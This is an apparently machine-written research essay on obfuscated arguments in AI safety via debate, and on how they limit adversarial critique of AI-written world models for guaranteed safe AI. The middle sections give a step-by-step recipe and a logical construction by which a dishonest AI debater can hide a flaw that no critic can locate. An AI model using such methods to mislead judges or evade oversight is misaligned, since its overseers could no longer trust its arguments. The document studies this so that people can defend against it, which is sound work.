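# Obfuscated arguments and the limits of adversarial critique of complex world models

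## Debate, world models and the task of finding a flaw

An obfuscated argument is one with a flaw that neither its author nor its critic can feasibly locate, even when both know that the conclusion is false. The term comes from research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors by having two of them argue in front of a judge. The problem also affects some plans for safe AI that rely on very large mathematical models of the world. AI systems would write these models, and no person could read one in full, so the obvious candidates to find the errors are other AI systems.

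### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is an explicit mathematical or computational description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks, with a proof or a bound, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system picks its actions, as long as the verifier can show that they meet the specification.

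Without a world model, a verifier can prove things only about the system's outputs, such as that a controller never sends a command outside a given range. A command within that range could still black out a city, depending on the grid. The formal definition of a world model is therefore a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some events, such as what a particular engineer will do, can't be given reliable probabilities. In those cases the model can list the possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe under each one. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

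In an invented example, one AI system will control a regional power grid, and a second has written the world model. The model has 1,024 modules, covering transmission lines, generators, the protective relays that disconnect damaged equipment, weather, demand and control room staff. Each module is a part of the model with a stated boundary and a contract, which is a checkable statement of what the module assumes about the other parts and guarantees to them. The specification requires the probability of a large blackout, one that cuts off more than a million customers, to be below 1 in 1,000 in any year. The verifier produces a proof that the controller meets this requirement.

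That proof can be correct in every line while the grid is unsafe. Suppose one module treats relay failures as independent events, but in the real grid a cold night disables dozens of relays together. The proof is still valid, but its figure of 1 in 1,000 does not apply to the real grid. An error counts as a flaw only if it changes the conclusion, as this one does, so a mistyped cable length that shifts the risk in the ninth decimal place does not count.

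Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and give a simple formula for it. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each time step, then a proof that holds in the model over n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. If the model of the invented grid uses hourly steps and has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, confidence over the 8,760 hours of a year is about 99.1%. The remaining doubt, roughly 0.9%, is almost nine times the blackout risk that the specification allows. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody knows ε, and nobody does in the case of the relay flaw.

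Testing the model against past data is of limited help. Relays seldom fail together on ordinary days, so the grid model could forecast those days very well and still be wrong about joint failures. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, though the literature surveyed there uses "world model" more broadly, mostly for learned models.

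### Who writes the model, and who checks it

Engineers already write world models by hand for systems such as aircraft controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this can work for systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or fragile ecosystems. They discuss, as one alternative, having large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random choices, so that many runs produce a distribution of outcomes. Its main advantage over a neural network trained to simulate the world is that people can in principle read the code. How much safety it provides depends on the audit. On their scale from 0 to 5, such a program can reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, and even level 3 requires human experts in the field to audit the model fully.

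In the largest public effort in this direction, the audit has quickly become the hard part. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme with a plan to use frontier AI to help domain experts build mathematical models of complex real-world dynamics. ARIA later cancelled that strand and moved its £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification, partly because general AI systems had improved faster than expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes AI agents that write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, with no matching gain in anyone's ability to check it. She argues that as machines take over the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A world model contains a very large number of such assumptions. The uses she has in mind include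 energy grid balancing and grid modelling.

Earlier versions of the plan relied on people to check the world model. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes language models near human level that would assemble much of human knowledge into one model spanning many scales, which people would then verify line by line. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple argues that humans could not check an incomprehensibly complex plan but might be able to check the concepts and specification behind it, because scientific principles are far simpler than engineering blueprints. That is plausible for the laws of electricity, but less so for the relay settings, maintenance backlogs and operator habits that would fill most of a grid model. People would also struggle to check every line produced by what Kolly and Segerie call one of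 the most ambitious scientific projects in human history.

So AI systems also have a role in checking. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could critique proposed specifications. Kolly and Segerie have language models search for extreme situations in which an outcome satisfies the specification but people are still unhappy with it. Ammann wants tools that show human auditors counterexamples and hidden assumptions. None of them explicitly proposes a contest between an author, the AI system that writes the world model, and a critic, an AI system rewarded for showing that the model is wrong. That step is a small inference from their proposals. If people cannot read the model and do not trust its author, they need a reader that can find flaws and has a reason to report them. The work on debate is the best-developed account of how to use such a reader.

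### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge, who could know far less than either debater, decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The debaters would be trained by self-play, like the systems that mastered Go. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical matter.

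"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path down it. Because each debater chooses the points that most damage the other's case, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

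A recursive debate applies the same idea to a claim too big to check. The author splits the claim into subclaims, the critic picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a judge can decide the last claim directly. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. She splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. Bob cannot win if Alice told the truth at the start. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes 200 rounds, although the range contains more numbers than anyone could list.

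The same arithmetic is attractive for the invented grid. The author claims that all 1,024 modules are sound. In each round, the critic names the half of the remaining modules that contains the flaw, so after ten rounds the judge has only one module to read.

Irving and colleagues express the hope for debate in terms of complexity theory, which classes problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows only moderately with the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can settle only easy questions. If Alice may make a statement x and Bob a reply y, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) comes out true?". Each further round adds another layer of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question,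 optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs.

The result about optimal play assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and limits only the judge's. In the prime-counting game, the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and one primality test. As far as anyone can tell, Bob has to know the true counts to say which half is false, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2 to the power n/2 steps for numbers of n binary digits. At 200 binary digits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. A real Bob would therefore lose to a lying Alice, even though she could not compute the true count either.

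Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later described a more realistic hope, that debaters would hold compact internal representations of a problem and could unpack only the parts in dispute. They came to think this too optimistic after human debaters built arguments whose errors nobody could find. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that unpacking matters because a computation that is short for an AI system can be too long for the system ever to write out in a form humans can judge, so a judge will only ever see a limited path through it.

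The 2018 experiment does not test this point, because its critic was not short of computation in the way that a critic of a huge model might be. Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge and showed it six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater, each committed to an answer in advance, took turns choosing them. Unlike the judge, both debaters saw the whole image, and they could search thousands of continuations before every move.

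Irving and colleagues also noted that halving works for a simulation without randomness but can fail when each step includes noise. A dishonest author can then choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the outcome as a whole is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. For the grid, this is a reason to debate the modules and their probabilities rather than one simulated winter.

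### Knowing, locating and convincing

"Finding a flaw" covers three abilities: knowing that an error exists, locating it, and convincing someone else of it. A critic can have one without the next. An accountant whose ledger is out by £90 knows that it contains an error, but she may have no idea which of ten thousand entries is wrong. Once she finds the entry, she may still have to persuade a client who cannot read a ledger.

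In the grid example, the critic might know the model is flawed because its own rough model puts the blackout risk at 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 1,000, and it has good reason to trust its own figure. To locate the flaw, it has to point to the module that treats relay failures as independent. To convince the judge, it has to offer evidence the judge can check, such as outage records from a cold night when forty relays failed within an hour. If its only evidence is another simulation as large as the first, the judge can't check that either.

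In each round of the ten-round debate, the critic has to name which half of the remaining modules contains the flaw. A critic that knows only that a flaw exists can do no better than guess. If one module is at fault, the chance that all ten guesses are right is 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance of finding it by opening one module at random. The critic also can't simply report that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can make the same vague accusation against a good model.

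Irving and colleagues saw part of the gap when they wrote that intentional lies would become "trivial to discover if not to refute" if each debater could inspect the other's internal computations. Barnes and Christiano describe a troublesome case that separates all three abilities. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the argument fails, and the honest one cannot convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would have turned up by now. A locatable flaw, by contrast, is one that a critic can point to, with evidence a judge can check, using computation comparable to the author's. It is an open question how many of the flaws in an AI-written world model would be locatable, and people who worry about this can respond in four ways.

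Researchers can conclude that adversarial critique fails on large objects, including world models. They can keep the critic but change its task so that it no longer has to point to the exact error. They can restrict how authors build models so that flaws can still be located. Or they can accept that some flaws will stay hidden and design systems that remain safe despite them.

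## The case that critics cannot find the error in a large argument

The evidence that critics fail on large arguments comes mainly from debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had humans play the roles that AI systems would have in a debate, to see whether the rules favoured honesty. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a setup with two debaters who understood the question well and a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could mislead the judge.

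Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters were people who had thought a lot about physics, and the judges were mostly workers hired online. Many of these judges paid too little attention, so the team started screening them. A judge had to answer all five questions in a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, because the team needed judges who found the physics hard.

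The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates were unreliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and drew attention away from weak points. So the team moved to a recursive format. Each debater supported an answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with only one disputed objection.

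### Cross-examination

The stricter format exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the total displacement increases. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could adopt the meaning that made that step true.

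Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their earlier statements. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If its answers contradict each other, the opponent can quote them to the judge, and if they are consistent, the opponent knows which step to attack. Saving a copy is easy with an AI system, but humans can't be copied, so the team proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

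Cross-examination works against an author who keeps changing position, but not against one who states a huge argument clearly and sticks to it when neither side knows where the error is. All the saved copies give the same answers, and a copy asked which step is wrong can truthfully reply that it doesn't know. The theoretical result assumes that once the author has committed to every detail, the critic can work out which detail is false. Barnes and colleagues recognised that real debaters would often lack the computing power to do this, and called this limitation the long computation problem.

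Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to travel the same distance, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one jet would travel farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge, but the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

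### The argument trees

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that this was a general problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples as trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node of a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers lower down are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. The flaw can be a dishonest answer that is obviously worse than the honest one, or a group of answers that fails to imply the answer above it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

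Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of some honest arguments for comparison, and these were just as unwieldy. The tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf, a small claim that a judge would decide directly, was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

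A short calculation shows why the judge needs so much confidence. The debates used a logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises a debater who is nearly certain of something false. If the honest debater puts a claim at 99.9% and the dishonest one puts it at 96%, the honest debater has the better expected score only if the true probability is above about 98.9%. The small gap between the two estimates compounds over a long argument. An argument that needs 30 independent steps to be right has a 97% chance of holding when each step is 99.9% certain, but a 29% chance when each is 96% certain.

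Researchers already knew that the best play in a debate could require infeasible amounts of computation. Barnes and Christiano then observed that people arguing in ordinary language could often produce such situations, and that the resulting arguments were hard to tell from honest ones. Work on debate has since treated this as a central obstacle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could fail to give the same result as a full examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes finding a way to avoid them as an area of active research.

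The evidence is weaker than its influence suggests. The team had largely replaced statistical comparisons with quick internal trials, so the finding rests on worked examples and the participants' experience, without a measure of how often dishonest debaters won. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can make such arguments. They had constructed a number of them, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think other people should necessarily be convinced.

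### A recipe for hiding an error

The more general part of the case is a method for constructing obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano set out roughly as follows.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer if people accept it, even when it is in fact false.
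4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer. Then defend each of these two claims in the same way.

The subclaim's 50% chance of being true hides the error. If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or it does not imply the answer. The critic would attack the subclaim if it were obviously false and the implication if the subclaim were obviously true, but at even odds the critic has no reason to choose one over the other. The argument's author also doesn't know which is wrong, and doesn't need to.

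Formal logic gives an exact version. Let F be a false claim that the author wants to defend. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. The author picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

If A is false, claim 1 is wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, because it leads from something true to something false. So exactly one of them is wrong, and each has a 50% chance of being the one. To defend claim 1, the author picks another even-chance statement, B, and claims:

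- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A

To defend claim 2, the author does the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

The argument now has four leaves. Suppose that A and C are both true. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 hold, because each ends in A, which is true. "A implies F" is false, so 2.1 leads from a true statement to a false one and is wrong. Claim 2.2 starts from 2.1, which is false, so it counts as true. The other cases work in the same way:

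| A | B or C | The only false leaf | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | B true | 1.1 | 1 in 4 |
| False | B false | 1.2 | 1 in 4 |
| True | C true | 2.1 | 1 in 4 |
| True | C false | 2.2 | 1 in 4 |

The author can repeat this as often as necessary. Splitting a true claim produces two true claims, and splitting a false claim produces one true claim and one false one. Each level therefore doubles the number of leaves but keeps exactly one false. After k levels, each of the 2ᵏ leaves has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being the false one. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves, so any leaf that a judge examines is about 99.9% likely to be true, although the conclusion is certainly false.

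The method works only if the author has a supply of statements that the critic can't easily settle. The false leaf's position depends on whether A is true, then whether B or C is true, and so on down the tree, so a critic that could settle ten such statements in turn would find it. In pure logic, these statements can be unrelated to F, but a judge could notice that A has nothing to do with F. The requirements that a subclaim be substantial and sound honest make the method usable in a real subject but harder to carry out.

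### Factoring

Some problems naturally contain uncertain statements. The standard example concerns prime numbers. A computer can show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. In one simple test, if an odd number n is prime, then dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 times 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable test of the same kind, works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the factors of such numbers.

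*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest author, Alice, can hide an error from a critic, Bob. She takes a number that is the product of two large secret primes and claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob runs a fast primality test and knows that she is wrong somewhere, as Alice does if she runs it too. When Bob picks an interval to dispute, she divides it into smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each. The number has only two prime factors, so at most two of her claims in any round are false.

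Alice has to do almost no work. Bob, however, would have to know roughly where a factor lies to pick a false interval reliably, and by the end of the debate he would have to know exactly. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit test number, about 2,000 correct choices between halves would identify a factor. A critic that could reliably win this debate could therefore factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is infeasible.

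Barnes and Christiano do not think that this trick would defeat a debate. Bob can present a fairly short proof that his test is correct, and a judge can understand that finding a mistake in it is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If Alice can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor shows very little. The judge could therefore refuse to accept arguments like Alice's. The factoring example shows that a false claim can be easy to recognise but hard to refute step by step. The physics debates matter because the judge had no similar way to recognise that an obfuscated argument should be rejected.

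### The same complaint fits a sound argument

An honest critic gains little by reporting that an argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same of a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano compare how a sound argument and an obfuscated one look to the judge. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which a few errors would ruin the conclusion. One debater says the chance of an error is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high. The steps the judge examines will all be correct if the argument is sound, and almost all correct if it is obfuscated. Suppose a judge starts with even odds between a sound argument of 1,024 steps and an obfuscated one of the same length with a single false step. If 50 randomly chosen steps all prove correct, the judge should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 51%.

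Any simple rule for such cases therefore sacrifices either completeness, the property that an honest author can win, or soundness, the property that a dishonest author cannot win on average. Debate loses completeness if the critic can win by asserting that a flaw exists somewhere, because dishonest critics can then defeat every long argument. If the author instead wins whenever the critic fails to produce a flaw, obfuscated arguments succeed and debate loses soundness.

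Other rules from the experiments don't remove the difficulty. One rule let an honest debater express a joint doubt, such as giving claim A a 50% chance and claim B a 0% chance if A is true. The critic can then accurately say that the two claims can't both be right, but the judge still doesn't know which one to read. Another rule made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose the next topic. On AXRP, Barnes explained that an honest debater would recover those points on reaching the opponent's mistake, while a dishonest one attacking a sound argument would keep losing points. But an honest critic of an obfuscated argument also keeps losing points, because it almost never reaches the mistake.

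### Small arguments and robust arguments

A critic that doesn't know where to look can check steps at random. In an argument of 1,024 steps with one flaw, 50 random checks find the flaw 4.9% of the time. Raising the chance to 92% would take more than 940 checks, nearly the whole argument. But if 5% of the steps are flawed, 50 checks find at least one flaw about 92% of the time, because the chance that they all miss is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. This chance depends on the share of flawed steps and hardly at all on the length of the argument, so 50 checks would work as well on a million steps with the same share of flaws.

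A debate that follows a single path is less effective than 50 separate checks. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a total that is too large to count exactly. Suppose one debater overstates the total by 8, claiming 4 too many in each half of the range, 2 too many in each quarter, and 1 too many in each eighth. If the debaters can only roughly estimate the counts for large ranges, the critic can't detect these excesses and has to guess which part to dispute. After three rounds, the disputed part contains about one error, and each further guess has an even chance of excluding it. In general, the critic will probably miss every error if the number of rounds is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

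Barnes and Christiano conclude from this kind of reasoning that people can trust an argument only if random search would find its flaws. Random search can work if the argument is small. With 60 steps instead of 1,024, the same 50 checks would find a single flaw 83% of the time. It can also work if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion stays true unless many steps are wrong. If the conclusion fails only when at least 5% of the steps are wrong, 50 clean checks are good evidence for it, provided the judge is accurate. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would raise at least one false alarm in 50 checks about 39% of the time.

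This is a large retreat from the original hope that a single path through an enormous argument would be enough. Barnes and Christiano now expected that trustworthy arguments might have to be small relative to the computation used in training, though they could still be too large for an unaided human to understand. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA (Merlin-Arthur). This is the class of problems where a prover can write out a complete proof of moderate length and a checker with limited time can verify it, possibly using random choices.

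One reader proposed avoiding the problem by making both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can follow. Each could then quote any unsupported passage in the other's text. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down, which limits debate to MA again. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI system that submits a large change to a computer program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism beforehand.

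Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough, because experts often know things they can't easily spell out. A physicist can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer because of concepts and instincts formed by long experience. An argument that convinces a layperson can't rely on these, so it is much longer and has a different structure. This also explains how a debater can know that a conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it, since the physicist reaches the answer without going through the steps that the opponent has chosen. Barnes and Christiano don't estimate how many decisions are like this. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, is meant to get around this limit by having the critic give probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

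### Objections from the time

Honest and obfuscated arguments can look alike, which is a problem for the most obvious objection, that obfuscated arguments should look suspicious. One possible sign of obfuscation is that the argument differs from the debater's own reasons for the belief, but an honest debater also has to replace private intuitions with steps that a judge can follow. Another sign is that the argument is long and fails if any one of many steps fails, but the honest physics arguments had the same structure. Even experts don't always recognise a bad argument by its appearance, since mathematicians have sometimes accepted false proofs for years.

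The judge must be the one to become suspicious. Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that some arguments in mechanics might strike her as fishy, because an argument from energy is usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A human judging an argument by a far more capable AI system would often be in the same position.

Another reader suggested that the honest critic should instead debate whether anyone could find a flaw in an argument of this kind. If the critic convinced the judge that nobody could, its failure to find one would no longer count against it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obvious next step, but they worried that the critic's reasons would often be impressions gained from solving many problems, such as a feeling that one approach is messy and another is clean. Debate conveys such knowledge poorly because the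 evidence is spread over all the cases the critic has seen.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to make this challenge more concrete. In the factoring example, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors. If she again claims that there are none, he reveals them, and the judge learns that she makes such claims without knowing whether they are true. The method requires Bob to create problems that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't distinguish from the real one. This is easy with products of primes but infeasible for some other hard problems. Alice could also say that she doesn't know the answer to the test problem, and Bob would then have to argue that the two problems are equally hard.

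The same reader wondered whether the problem was specific to physics, and found it odd that the honest debater in the ball example had doubted each part of the argument equally. Anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done the same, so the debater's knowledge of physics had apparently not helped at all to locate the flaw. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find it, but nobody had tested this systematically. A better physicist might have spotted the error, and the trick might not work in other subjects. But Barnes and Christiano noted that humans may not be naturally good at constructing these arguments, so AI systems might do it better.

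The most promising objection came later, in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over a great many steps. This is easy to do with prime factors but could be difficult in many other subjects, where a lie might soon lead to a contradiction. Perhaps people could recognise the circumstances in which such an argument is possible.

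The reply granted part of this. Weak forms of obfuscation seemed common. For example, Alice may present her best answer so far while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. In most of those cases, a critic with more computing power than the author can win, and the judge can see whether the verdict changes with the resources on each side. Factoring is different because a critic that searches for a long time without finding a factor has gained almost nothing. To dismiss the problem, someone would have to show that such all-or-nothing searches arise only in problems with additional structure that a critic can exploit, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have shown this.

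## The case that the same is true of world models

The physics debates used arguments in ordinary language, so extending their result to world models is an inference. For the invented power grid, the safety argument is that if all 1,024 modules describe the real grid correctly, the risk of a large blackout is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The modules, with their equations and parameters, correspond to the steps of a debater's argument, and the safety bound corresponds to the conclusion. An error in a module is a flaw only if correcting it would make the verifier reject the controller. Suppose the verifier has proved a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. If correcting an error raised the risk to 1 in 1,500, the verifier would still accept the controller, but it would reject the controller if the correction raised the risk to 1 in 200.

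In the recipe for obfuscated arguments, the error can lie either in a subclaim or in the step from that subclaim to the conclusion. The comparison is inexact here, because a verifier checks every implication in its proof, so a false bound has to come from a false description of the grid. This leaves far fewer places where the error could be, but contracts between modules add some back. Suppose one module guarantees that the power lines in a valley stay below 80°C, and another module's contract states that lines below 80°C do not sag into the trees. If the lines sag into the trees next summer, either they ran hotter than the first module allows or they sagged at a lower temperature than the second allows. The verifier can show that the two modules fit together, but neither it nor a critic who knows only what happened can show which one is false.

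### A model that everyone knows is wrong

Suppose the regulator publishes the total customer-hours lost to outages each year. When the author runs the grid model on last year's weather, its total is too low by five standard deviations, or five times the typical random variation from year to year. The author and the critic now both know the model is wrong, but the fault could be in any of its 1,024 modules, because the total depends on all of them.

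How hard the error is to find depends on how it is spread across the modules. If the modules' outage figures vary independently and by equal amounts, the standard deviation of the total is 32 times that of a single module, because 32 is the square root of 1,024. The shortfall is five standard deviations of the total, or 160 standard deviations of a single module's figure. If one module is responsible for all of it, anyone with separate outage records for that module will see the error at once. If all the modules share it equally, each is off by about 0.16 of a standard deviation, and a critic would need roughly 370 years of records from one module to detect the error with reasonable confidence.

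Small errors of this kind can still reverse the verdict. Suppose a large blackout requires ten failures in a row, and the model's probability for each is 20% too low. The model's blackout risk is then too low by a factor of about nine, so a proven risk of 1 in 2,000 is really about 1 in 215. In the physics debates, a single step of an obfuscated argument could be plainly false, but the critic here is in much the same position. It knows that the conclusion is wrong but has no particular module to report.

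### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described a more general form of this difficulty in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). To predict the result of an experiment, a physicist needs the theory under test, other theories about how the instruments work, and assumptions about the apparatus. If the prediction fails, at least one of these theories or assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

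Astronomers ran into this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus did not move as Newton's law of gravitation predicted, they kept the law and inferred that there was an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, some of them searched for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist. This time the law was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. The failed predictions alone did not show whether astronomers should add a planet or change the law.

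Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each piece until he finds the broken one, but a doctor can't dissect a patient and has to work from symptoms that affect the whole body. A world model written as code is somewhat like a watch, since a critic can open any module and read its equations. But to find out whether those equations are true of the grid, the critic needs observations, and the model's predictions of many observations depend on dozens of modules at once.

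Duhem's argument is useful here because it applies even to entirely honest models, but it establishes less than the debate result. It concerns only what follows logically from one failed prediction. Physicists do find false hypotheses by running further experiments, and Duhem thought their good sense would usually settle the matter eventually. Showing that a flaw is infeasible to find, rather than just not yet found, requires an argument about computation.

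### Bad assets in financial products

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives such an argument for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans and divides the payments between investors. A 2011 magazine version of the paper uses the example of a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells a claim to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and if defaults are independent, the chance of that is below 1 in 1,000.

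The bank may know that some of the loans are "lemons", economists' term for worthless goods that look sound. The economist Peter DeMarzo had shown that a single CDO largely protects buyers from this, because the bank's own share takes the first losses. Arora and colleagues asked what happens when a bank sells thousands of products at once. In their model, the loans come in N classes of similar assets. Assets default half the time in a good class and always in a lemon class. There are at most 2n lemon classes, and only the bank knows which they are. The bank creates M products, each from D assets of different classes, and publishes each product's full contents. In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum, or nothing if defaults exceed the expected number by some safety margin.

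A modest number of lemons can ruin such a product. A pool of 10,000 good assets will have about 5,000 defaults, with a standard deviation of 50. If the product stops paying when there are more than 5,150 defaults, it fails about 0.13% of the time. With 600 lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,300, and the product fails about 99.9% of the time. The bank can therefore profit by concentrating its lemons in some of the products, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap.

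To look for a booby trap, a buyer can draw the whole portfolio as a network, with a line from each product to every asset class it contains. A booby trap is a dense subgraph, a group of products and classes with unusually many lines between them. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set of 2n classes, but Arora and colleagues assume that real buyers can't do anything equivalent. Their planted dense subgraph assumption is that, for a certain range of sizes, no efficient algorithm can tell a random network from one in which somebody has planted a dense subgraph. This is a conjecture, more specialised than P ≠ NP. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption system that relies partly on a related version. Arora and colleagues adopted almost the strongest form that known algorithms don't rule out, so better algorithms would reduce the losses they calculate.

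The table compares those losses for the maximum number of lemon classes. Without pooling, the lemons would cost buyers n. The figures assume 16 times as many asset classes as products and 10,000 assets in each product, and they ignore constant factors.

| What the bank sells | Loss with random pools | Loss with a booby trap |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | n | n |
| Products that pay all or nothing | n × N/(M√D) = 0.16n | n × √(N/M) = 4n |
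| Products whose payments shrink gradually | n × N/(MD) = 0.0016n | n × √(N/(MD)) = 0.04n |

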